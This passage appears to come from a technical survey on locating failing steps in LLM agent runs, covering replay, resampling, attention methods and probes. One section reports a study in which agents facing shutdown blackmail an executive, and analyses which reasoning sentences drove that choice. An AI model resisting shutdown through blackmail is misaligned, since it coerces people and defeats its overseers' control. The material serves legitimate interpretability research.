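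A single failed run doesn't provide a base rate to check. A judge might reasonably blame the sample query for the shop agent's choice of date, but we would have to run the agent without the sample to see whether the query made a difference.

### Replaying a run

In a replay, the researcher restores the state the agent was in just before a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the same agent continue several times. The researcher then does the same without the change and compares the success rates. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to score diagnoses:

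effect = (successes after the changed action ÷ k) − (successes after the original action ÷ k)

where k is the number of continuations, five in their study. Suppose the shop agent succeeds in all five continuations after a query on the shipping date. After its original query it succeeds once, because it happens to notice the problem. The effect of the correction is then 100% − 20% = 80 percentage points.

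The second term is a placebo. It removes the successes that the agent would have achieved just by trying again, which would otherwise be credited to even a useless diagnosis. These successes can be common. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which restarting the agent at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, rarely led to success. Yet when they restarted it at a random step and changed nothing, it succeeded 27.7% of the time.

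The tests take place in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, chose a step in each and proposed one replacement action. The software discarded any free-text explanation in that action, so the models couldn't tell the agent what to do. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the largest effect, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the smallest, at 32.3. Haiku reached 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the differences between models in the main comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

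One run ended with an incomplete e-mail to a customer about compensation for late deliveries. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43. The agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five after its original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five continuations with the original refund. The two diagnoses might look equally plausible to a reader.

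Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose, which is roughly how a benchmark based on labels would rank them. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repair. A successful repair doesn't prove that the error began at the repaired step, because a late correction can fix a run that went wrong much earlier. To identify the failing step, a researcher also has to test the earlier steps.

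Several other groups use replay to check a diagnosis. *DoVer* (2025) treats a judge's attribution as a hypothesis, and *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) scores each step's responsibility by intervening on it. For coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task, which filters out some lucky successes.

Replay doesn't need activations, so it also works with closed models, provided that the developer can still call the model and restore its environment. It is therefore the standard for judging the methods in later sections. If a probe or a text judge identifies a failing step, correcting that step in a replay should change the outcome.

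### Using the rerun to revise the diagnosis

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the result of the replay back into the diagnosis. It is meant for silent failures, in which the agent finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. A model reads the log, identifies a suspected step and writes a patch specific to that diagnosis. The agent then resumes from that step with the patch. If the patched run succeeds, the model compares the two runs to refine its choice of step.

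For the shop agent, the patch might be an instruction, inserted before the query, to count orders by shipping date. If the answer changes from 41 to 37, the model can compare the runs and identify the query as the step where they first differ. On four benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge model. The gains were largest on logs of structured tool use.

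Because a patch of this kind gives the agent information, the same message might have worked just as well two steps earlier or later. If so, the success would show little about the suspected step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Lin and colleagues included controls with a placebo message and with a patch at the wrong step, but didn't explain how the software restored the earlier state or report how closely the reruns matched the original runs.

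### Where the chance of success falls

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to test the labels themselves. They define the prefix value V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent will succeed if it resumes after step t with the steps left in its budget. At the start of a run, this is the agent's normal success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is zero. The loss at step t is

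Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

and over a failed run the losses add up to the initial success rate. In an invented run that starts at 0.6, a step that lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.1 accounts for two thirds of the loss.

The study used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for checking whether a fix works. The main agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted each task eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28, so those tasks couldn't show where a failed run differed from the agent's own successful runs. The failed runs in the study came from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times.

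For each run, the software re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container and compared every output and changed file with the record. It dropped the run if anything differed, apart from values such as timestamps. The agent then continued the run eight times from each of a series of starting steps, spaced five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between one starting step and the next, the researchers tested steps in between. They then raised the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop. Each run took 331 continuations on average.

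Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the same logs and marked the first mistake in each. Shen and colleagues then measured the success rate just before and just after each marked step, and repeated the study with a smaller model.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the 150 tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Labels at which the success rate did not drop | 66% | 63% |
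| Judges' answers that named the step with the largest drop | 7 of 188 | 14 of 240 |
| Successful runs in which the GPT-6 judges found a mistake | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Typical position of the largest drop | 28% of the way through | 27% of the way through |

The judges also often disagreed with one another. Apart from the two GPT-6 models, which usually gave the same answer, the most similar pair agreed on 21 of 57 runs. Some of their labels for the main agent came before the largest drop and others after it, and 43 of the 162 labels came after the agent had practically no chance of success. The judges put 31% of their labels on code edits, but only 6% of the largest drops happened at an edit. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the first edit, usually while the agent was reading files. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to focus on the wrong class, and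 its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

A human engineer who labelled some of the runs did only somewhat better. The researchers tested ten of the labels, and the success rate did not drop at five of them, although the engineer flagged only one of ten successful runs.

The minimum of 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step is too few to detect a small drop in success rate. At success rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 17 percentage points, so some labelled steps with no measured drop may have a small one. Large drops would usually have been visible, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps that the judges marked showed a drop of 20 points or more.

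A step with little or no drop in prefix value can still be the failing step under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the drop compares the agent's action with what the agent usually does at that point. If the shop agent chooses the order date 19 times out of 20, its chance of success is about 5% before the query and zero afterwards. The drop is small, yet replacing the query would fix the run. This probably explains much of the contrast with ReplayRCA, where models chose steps by reading and still achieved large repairs. Canale and Soulis selected tasks that their agents failed repeatedly, so the agents' usual behaviour was causing the failures.

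Shen and colleagues' result is most relevant to deciding when to abandon a run and start again. They calculated that restarting the main agent at points chosen using their measurements would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge placed its label would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would interrupt runs that were going well. In 240 actual restarts at the points chosen using the measurements, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. The calculated gain for the smaller agent was only 5 points.

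The study also suggests that some failures have no single failing step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When the researchers simulated the full procedure on curves with a known answer, even it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Benchmarks that require an exact match may therefore require more precision than the runs allow. The evidence is narrow, since both agents use Qwen models on one benchmark and the four main judges come from one company. About 31% of the main agent's continuations and 58% of the smaller agent's ran out of steps, so part of the measured loss reflects the shrinking step budget.

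### Whether the replay matches the run

A replay can go wrong without any visible sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states in a simulated tool environment, using a scripted agent so that no language model added randomness. They saved a snapshot of each state, restored it several times and compared the continuations with the live run. They used hashes, which are short codes computed from each snapshot's contents, to confirm that the copies were identical.

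They then switched on random tool failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states, and at 20% they diverged in 20 states. The software used a sequence of random numbers to decide which calls would fail, and the snapshot didn't record the live run's position in that sequence. The copies started from a different position, so different calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the live run.

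The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states and the final grades never differed, so comparing the copies or the grades would have missed the problem. An exact match matters most when a researcher compares two individual runs and attributes every difference to one change. When a researcher compares success rates over many continuations, the random failures can differ from those in the live run as long as they are equally likely with and without the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such mismatches alter the behaviour of agents that run on language models.

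Other hidden state can affect what the agent can do next. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the recorded outputs, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference was harmless, since 25 of the mismatches under the original settings began with text about when a login would expire. Ignoring the printed text raised the totals to 66 and 70. The remaining gap came from four runs with matching outputs and test results but different records in the phone database.

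In another run, even the databases matched after both kinds of replay. Liu and Lu then logged out of each copy and tried to use an earlier login token. The token still worked in one copy but not in the other, because the list of cancelled tokens depended on information outside the database. An agent continuing from these two states could have met an error in only one of them.

### A checklist for a valid replay

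1. Save the exact input to every model call, the model's settings and the full state of the environment, including login sessions, the clock and the position of any random-number stream.
2. Replay the run without changes first. Compare the tool results and stored data with the original run, as well as the final verdict.
3. Change one thing. If the change gives the agent a hint, try the same hint at a different step.
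4. Continue from the same state with the original action, using the same number of continuations and the same step budget.
5. Run enough continuations. At success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 32 percentage points with 5 on each side and about 12 with 32.
6. Test earlier steps before calling any step the failing one, and allow for the possibility that several steps share the loss.
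7. Report how many runs could not be replayed. Shen and colleagues had to discard about a quarter of theirs, and such runs may fail for different reasons from the rest.

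## Measuring how much each sentence in a reasoning trace matters

A replay can show that one step of a run caused the failure, but that step may contain a hundred sentences of reasoning. To explain the step, a researcher needs to know which sentences changed what the model did next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways to measure this. The first is to regenerate the text from a chosen sentence and compare the final answers. The second is to look for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The third is to block attention to a sentence and measure how later text changes.

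The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. From 1,000 problems in the MATH benchmark, the researchers chose 10 that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, because they couldn't measure changes in its answers if it always gave the same one. They took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating and managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking).

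### Resampling a sentence

One problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Hexadecimal is base 16, and each of its digits corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model eventually gets this right, but it starts with the wrong answer:

| Sentences | What the model writes |
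|---|---|
| 2–11 | Each digit is 4 bits, so five digits make 20 bits |
| 12 | It should check this, in case a leading zero affects the count |
| 13 | It could instead convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there |
| 14–33 | The number is 419,430 in decimal |
| 34–41 | 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 bits |
| 42–63 | This conflicts with 20, so it repeats the calculation and gets 19 again |
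| 64–66 | Perhaps the difference arises because leading zeros don't count |

Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue the trace 100 times from each sentence to find where its likely outcome changed. The share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, before the model had converted anything.

To score a sentence, they compare 100 continuations that keep it with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence at that point and carries on. Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and such a continuation shows little about what the old one contributed. They therefore convert both sentences to vectors with a small embedding model and keep the continuation only if the cosine similarity is below 0.8. This was the median similarity, so about half of all replacements pass. Counterfactual importance is the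 difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ its replacement, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A is the final answer with the original sentence, and A′ is the final answer with the replacement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

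KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose that without sentence 13, 60% of the answers are "20 bits" and 40% are "19 bits", and that with it the split is 10% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they give

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324 ≈ 0.75 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A sentence with no effect would score zero. The score has no direction: a sentence that moved the answers from 40/60 to 90/10, towards the wrong answer, would also score 0.75. Swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.55, so scores are comparable only if researchers compute them the same way round.

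In the real trace, sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote in its place. Two of them, which proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step, led to the right answer. Another began by stating that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which is the fact that resolves the problem, but its continuation ended in the wrong answer. Someone reading the log would probably have picked this alternative as the most promising of the five.

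### Why plans score high and calculations score low

Earlier studies usually measured a sentence's importance by forced answering. Bogdan and colleagues also used this method, comparing the forced answers just before and just after each sentence. Calculations were the most important category by that measure, but planning and backtracking ranked above calculations and recalled facts when the researchers measured counterfactual importance. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the resampling on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

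Both results can be right because forced answering shows when the trace contains enough to produce the answer, while resampling shows when the model became likely to get there. In the hexadecimal trace, a model forced to answer immediately after sentence 13 has only the 20-bit argument to go on, so forced answering misses the turning point. The forced answer can change as soon as the model works out 19 in sentence 41. But if a researcher deletes sentence 41 and lets the model continue, it will nearly always reach 19 again, because it has already written that the number lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹.

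Part of the contrast may come from noise. Replacements for calculations seldom differ in meaning from the originals, so few pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. If there are two possible answers and a sentence has no effect, chance alone produces an average score of about 0.015 nats with 50 replacements and 0.055 nats with 10.

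This matters when an agent makes the same error in most attempts. If the shop agent plans to count "orders dated in March" in 95 of 100 attempts, only five replacements will mention shipping. All five might lead to the right query, which would make the original sentence look decisive, but five continuations are weak evidence, so a researcher would have to generate many more.

### Receiver heads

The second method identifies the sentences that later text attends to. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculate how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, excluding the nearest few. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrate it on a handful of sentences. The researchers measure this concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest,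 and call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between kurtosis scores from one half of the problems and scores from the other half. Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between them was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention, and calculations received little. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model and also found that many of the top sentences contained planning or reflection on the work. *ATTNPO* (2026) searched separately for heads that focus on essential steps while the model writes its final answer.

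A head can attend to a sentence without the sentence affecting the answer, so Bogdan and colleagues tested whether the model needs its receiver heads. They disabled 512 of its 1,920 heads while it solved 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they disabled other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% and 53%, respectively. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference became clear only when about a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether any one sentence that the heads attend to affects the answer.

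A sentence's position in the trace affects its score. A sentence near the start shares the attention of the text that follows it with few other sentences, while one near the end shares it with over a hundred. This favors early sentences, but late sentences are closer on average to the text that attends to them, and nearby text gets more attention. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position overturned their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences.

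### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The third method keeps the recorded text the same but blocks every later token from attending to one chosen sentence, in all layers and heads. The researchers run the model on the trace with and without this restriction and compare its predicted probabilities for each later token, again by KL divergence. They then average the results within each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence gives a table of how strongly each sentence affects each later one.

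In the hexadecimal trace, the strongest links connect the decision to check the first answer (sentence 12) with the statement that the number has 19 bits (43) and the explanation about leading zeros (66). Another pair connects the decimal value (32) with the decision to recheck it (46) and the confirmation that it was correct (59). These links show how the model detected and resolved a contradiction, which counterfactual importance alone does not show.

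Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. The effect of Sᵢ on a later sentence is the probability that a similar sentence appears when Sᵢ is kept, minus the probability that one appears when Sᵢ is replaced with a different sentence. In one incorrect trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculates 187 − 98 = 89, but the correct answer is 90. In the next sentence, the model remarks that the difference seems large, and this sentence raises the probability of several later checks by about 0.25 to 0.32.

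The model makes the mistake earlier, when it adds up the 4s. It uses 48 for the units place, where there are 49, and later writes that it will recheck the hundreds place instead. The links help explain why the model checked its work, but a reader still has to do the arithmetic to find the error. An important sentence can be correct, and a wrong one can have little measured importance if the model makes the same mistake whenever it reaches that point.

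### How much the three methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the results using Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the same items:

| Comparison | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
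| Receiver-head attention and suppressed effect on later sentences | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |

Suppression and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.20 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.34 means about 12%. The sentence ranked first by one method will often rank much lower by another.

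Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But noise would have to be severe to explain most of the gap. By the usual correction for unreliable measurement, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2 only if the product of the two methods' reliabilities were about 0.25. Distance may also partly explain the positive correlations, since a sentence generally affects nearby sentences most, whichever method a researcher uses.

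The difference in what they measure is probably more important. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write. Suppression leaves the later text in place, so it captures only the sentence's direct effect given that text. Sentence 13 has a large total effect on the answer, 19 bits, because without it the model might never do the conversion. Its direct effect could be small, because sentence 41 can use the finished calculation. This also fits the higher correlation for nearby pairs, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects.

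The agreement between methods supports the claim that some sentences are unusually influential and that planning sentences are often among them. It is too weak to justify replacing resampling with a method that needs less compute, or identifying the cause of a particular error from attention alone. All three methods give consistent results on the hexadecimal trace, but that trace is a single chosen example.

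### When the model says it again later

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model expresses the same idea two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure an idea's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling it takes to keep the idea out of the trace. They also define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations where nothing similar to the sentence appears at any later point.

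They tested it on a scenario in which an agent learns from company e-mails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important by the original measure. By the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while declarations about the agent's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. These declarations also disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed what the agent did, although a person reading the log might well take them for the motive.

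The stricter measure also has a weakness because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later, and traces in which an idea never comes up may differ in other ways too. Macar and colleagues also note that their tests work only on text, so the tests can't rule out a motive the model represents internally without writing it down.

The same study found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero, as did sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate many candidate sentences at that point in the trace and chose one that expressed, for example, doubt. Some of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether. Inserted text was less likely to influence the model if the model would not have written it itself. So if a researcher rewrites the shop agent's plan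 by hand and sees no change, the plan may still have mattered.

### Whether a reader could find the same sentences

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a signed measure, which it calls advantage:

advantage = P(outcome, continuing after the step) − P(outcome, continuing before it)

The outcome can be a correct answer or the answer the model originally gave. Apart from its sign, the advantage is the same quantity as the loss Shen and colleagues measured for whole agent steps. Unlike KL, it doesn't grow when probability only shifts between two irrelevant answers. Calculating it also doesn't require filtering the replacements, which avoids small samples. But if a model solves a logic problem from any starting point, every step has an advantage near zero, including the steps the solution logically needs.

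One geometry trace contains two sentences about a possible error that look equally promising in the text. The first is about the problem set-up, and the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second is about the coordinates of one point, where the model finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

To test this more widely, the study had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems and continued each trace 50 times from every step. It counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, with extended reasoning switched off, fewer than 2% of steps qualified. Text judges with up to 32 billion parameters then rated the steps. Because the labels are noisy estimates, even a perfect judge could not have matched them all, but the best judge still scored only one-ninth of the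 maximum that the noise allowed.

Training the judges on measured examples helped, especially on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half the attainable score. When they flagged only the top 0.5% of steps in these traces, 55–60% of the flagged steps were consequential, close to the attainable 61–62%. On traces that ended correctly, they reached only 10–20% of the attainable score. The judges may have done better on failures partly because the step that gives the final answer is easy to spot and is often the consequential one in a wrong solution. A trained judge could therefore help choose which sentences of a failed step to resample first, but it can't replace the resampling.

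### When no sentence is decisive

Sometimes the cause is in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. 58% of the responses contained a consequential step when there was no hint, but only 15% did when a hint favoured one answer, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. If the sample query in the shop's tool description has the same effect, resampling the agent's sentences will show that none of them matters much, and the researcher will have to test the prompt instead.

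The influence of a hint can also spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on. They sampled 100 continuations of each version. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. Some reasoning errors may likewise come from many small biases in the same direction, in which case naming one most important sentence would be misleadingly precise.

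### AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that needs less compute and also covers the prompt. It explains one recorded trace without generating new text. It splits the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, usually sentences, and measures how much each unit contributes to the probability of every later one.

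AttriCoT removes one unit, runs the shortened text through the model once, and records the average log probability per token of each remaining unit. After doing this for every unit, it fits a linear model:

log probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣₜ I(yᵣ) + error

Here xₛ is a unit of the question, yᵣ is an earlier unit of the output, and I equals 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights α and β are the importance scores. The basic version removes one unit at a time, and the unit's weight is the resulting fall in log probability. If sentence 39 of the hexadecimal trace has an average log probability of −0.2 in the full text and −0.5 without sentence 33, then sentence 33 has an importance score of 0.3 for sentence 39.

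The linear model handles repetition badly because a sum of separate weights can't represent a case where either of two sentences is enough. Sentences 32 and 33 both give the value 419,430. Removing one leaves the other in place, so both may get low scores even if removing the pair would make sentence 39 very unlikely. A version of AttriCoT that also removes random pairs improved the results only slightly.

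To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. A larger total means a better ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the totals were:

| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors masking | Best ranking by a prompted model | Best attention shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
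| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 231 | 196 | 136 | 107 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 217 | 182 | 154 | 111 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3, 8B | 139 | 123 | 62 | 66 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 167 | 161 | 72 | 58 |

The prompted models read the trace and ranked the earlier sentences by importance, and they achieved 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's total. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, is much larger than the models it was judging. The attention shortcut used the model's internals at a single layer to estimate the effect of removing a sentence, and it mostly did no better than the prompted models. In this comparison, the useful information came from changing the text and measuring the model's response, and access to internals alone did not help.

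The comparison favours AttriCoT because the test removes sentences and measures log probabilities, which is also how AttriCoT produces its scores. The comparison doesn't show that AttriCoT would be better at finding the sentence that changed the final answer.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing text in favor of changes such as drawing a new action from the same model, or substituting a specific action or tool result. A text with a piece missing is unlike anything the agent would normally encounter, so the model may react to the gap as well as to the lost content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with suppressing attention. Resampling largely avoids this problem because the model writes every replacement itself.

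### Attribution across an agent's log

An agent's action may depend on a tool result or a stored memory rather than on its latest reasoning. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, search the log in two stages. They first divide it into components, such as a user message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. They then reveal the components to the model in order and calculate how likely the recorded action a is after each one:

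gain(Cᵢ) = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

In the second stage, they score each sentence s in the components with the highest gains by adding two quantities:

drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context)

The context is the log up to and including the component. A sentence with a high drop was needed for the action, and a sentence with a high hold is nearly enough to produce it alone. Measuring hold puts the model in conditions far from normal, because an agent never acts on one isolated sentence.

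In one example, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The component with the highest gain is an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop paid for itself. Within that message, the sentences about the money the laptop earned score highest.

The shop agent example shows a difficulty with the first stage. The numbers below are invented, and each log probability starts at −20 after the general instructions.

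| Component revealed | Log probability, order-date query | Log probability, shipping-date query | Gain for the order-date query | Change in its lead over the shipping-date query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description with the sample query | −15 | −18 | +5 | +3 |
| User's question | −6 | −7 | +9 | −2 |
| Plan to count orders dated in March | −1 | −6 | +5 | +4 |

The user's question has the largest gain because a query about March is unlikely until someone asks about March. But the question also makes the correct query more likely and reduces the wrong query's advantage over it. Qian and colleagues score only the recorded action, so their method would explain why the agent sent a query at all. To find out why the agent sent the wrong query, a researcher can score the difference between the wrong action and its correction, as in the last column.

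Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for the drop score alone, a difference of only about two cases. The labels are also based on what people inferred from reading, a weakness they share with failure benchmarks such as Who&When.

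A larger test gave much lower figures. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled the main cause of an action in about 1,350 runs, with a language model doing most of the work. The likelihood gain ranked that cause first in 37% of runs, while removing one component at a time did so in 54%. The order depended on the kind of action:

| Action to explain | Likelihood gain | Removing one component |
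|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15% | 70% |

The gain worked best when the user's instruction was usually the cause, which fits the shop example. Both methods did worse when other components separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, removal found 85% of the causes immediately before the action but only 37% of those further back. In long runs, intermediate steps often repeat information from the original source, so removing the source alone has little effect.

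### Choosing a method

Resampling takes far more compute than AttriCoT. Scoring every sentence of a 144-sentence trace by resampling takes about 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence, because the continuations that follow one sentence also serve as the baseline for the next. If each continuation is half as long as the trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens. AttriCoT needs one pass for each sentence in the trace and the question, and generates no tokens.

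| Method | Access needed | Cost for a 144-sentence trace | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The acting model, able to continue a partial trace | About 14,400 continuations | Total effect on the final answer or action |
| Receiver heads | Weights | One pass, once the heads are known | Attention received, which may have no effect |
| Attention suppression | Weights | About 144 passes | Direct effect on the predictions for later text |
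| AttriCoT | Probabilities of the recorded text | About 144 passes, plus one per sentence of the question | Direct effect on the recorded wording |
| Agentic attribution | Probabilities of the recorded action | One pass per component, then two per sentence in the top components | Change in the action's probability as text appears or disappears |

Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method because it never reads activations, but it usually requires open weights, since few providers of closed models report the probability of text that a user supplies. Resampling needs only generated text, but the researcher must be able to restart the model in the middle of its reasoning, which closed models that hide their traces don't allow. For those models, a researcher can still change a prompt or a tool result and sample the next action again.

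Resampling is the best way to find the sentence that changed the outcome, and it can take far less compute for an agent than for the mathematics traces. Once a replay has identified the failing step, the continuations can stop at the next tool call. If the shop agent wrote 20 sentences before its query, 2,000 short continuations would show where the order date became likely. Receiver heads or a trained judge could narrow the search further, as long as the final decision is based on resampling.

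If none of those sentences has much effect, the next candidates to check are the tool description, earlier tool results and any stored reflection note. Agentic attribution can rank them with little compute, preferably by comparing the wrong query with the correct one. The researcher should then change the top candidate and sample the query again. AttriCoT and attention suppression suit narrower questions, such as which earlier line supplied a wrong number the agent later used.

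## Finding the failing step with probes on activations

Replaying steps and resampling sentences require running the agent many times. A probe needs only one pass of a model over the log, but researchers must first train it on logs in which people have marked the failing step. Such probes find the failing step more often than small models that are asked to identify it. Part of that advantage comes from regularities in the benchmarks, so the scores mean little without several controls.

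### Training a probe on labelled steps

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, a frozen language model reads the whole log in one pass. At the last token of each step, the researchers save the residual stream at two points in every layer, after the attention heads and after the MLP. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers, so each step yields 56 vectors. The researchers train a separate probe for each of these 56 points.

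The training data are steps from Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs in which experts marked the failing step. That step gets the label y = 1, and every other step gets y = 0. The researchers first standardise each vector x, using means and standard deviations from the training logs only. The probe then computes a score s and a probability p:

s = w · x̂ + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training chooses w and b to minimise

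average of [ −π y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the probe's weights small. The class weight π is the number of ordinary steps for each failing step. In logs of nine steps with one failing step, π is 8, so a mistake on the failing step counts eight times as much as a mistake on any other. Without π, training could favor a probe that labels every step ordinary, because it would be right on eight of the nine steps.

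To diagnose a new log, the researchers score every step and pick the highest-scoring one as the failing step. In the shop example, if the plan scored −0.6, the query 1.1 and the answer 0.4 (invented numbers), they would pick the query. Each vector depends only on the text up to that step, so the probe, unlike a text judge that sees the whole log, can't use a later error message as evidence.

According to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, the agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, a closed model. The activations in the mechanistic study come from small open models that read the logs afterwards, so its probes provide no evidence about what the failed agent represented.

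### Scores on short and long logs

The study tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It compared the probes with three prompts that asked the same models to judge the whole log at once, judge one step at a time, or name the responsible agent and then the step. The short logs come from Who&When's algorithm-built teams and the long ones from its hand-built system. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method identified the exact failing step, including grafting, an intervention described below.

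| Reading model | Best prompt, short | Probe, short | Grafting, short | Best prompt, long | Probe, long | Grafting, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
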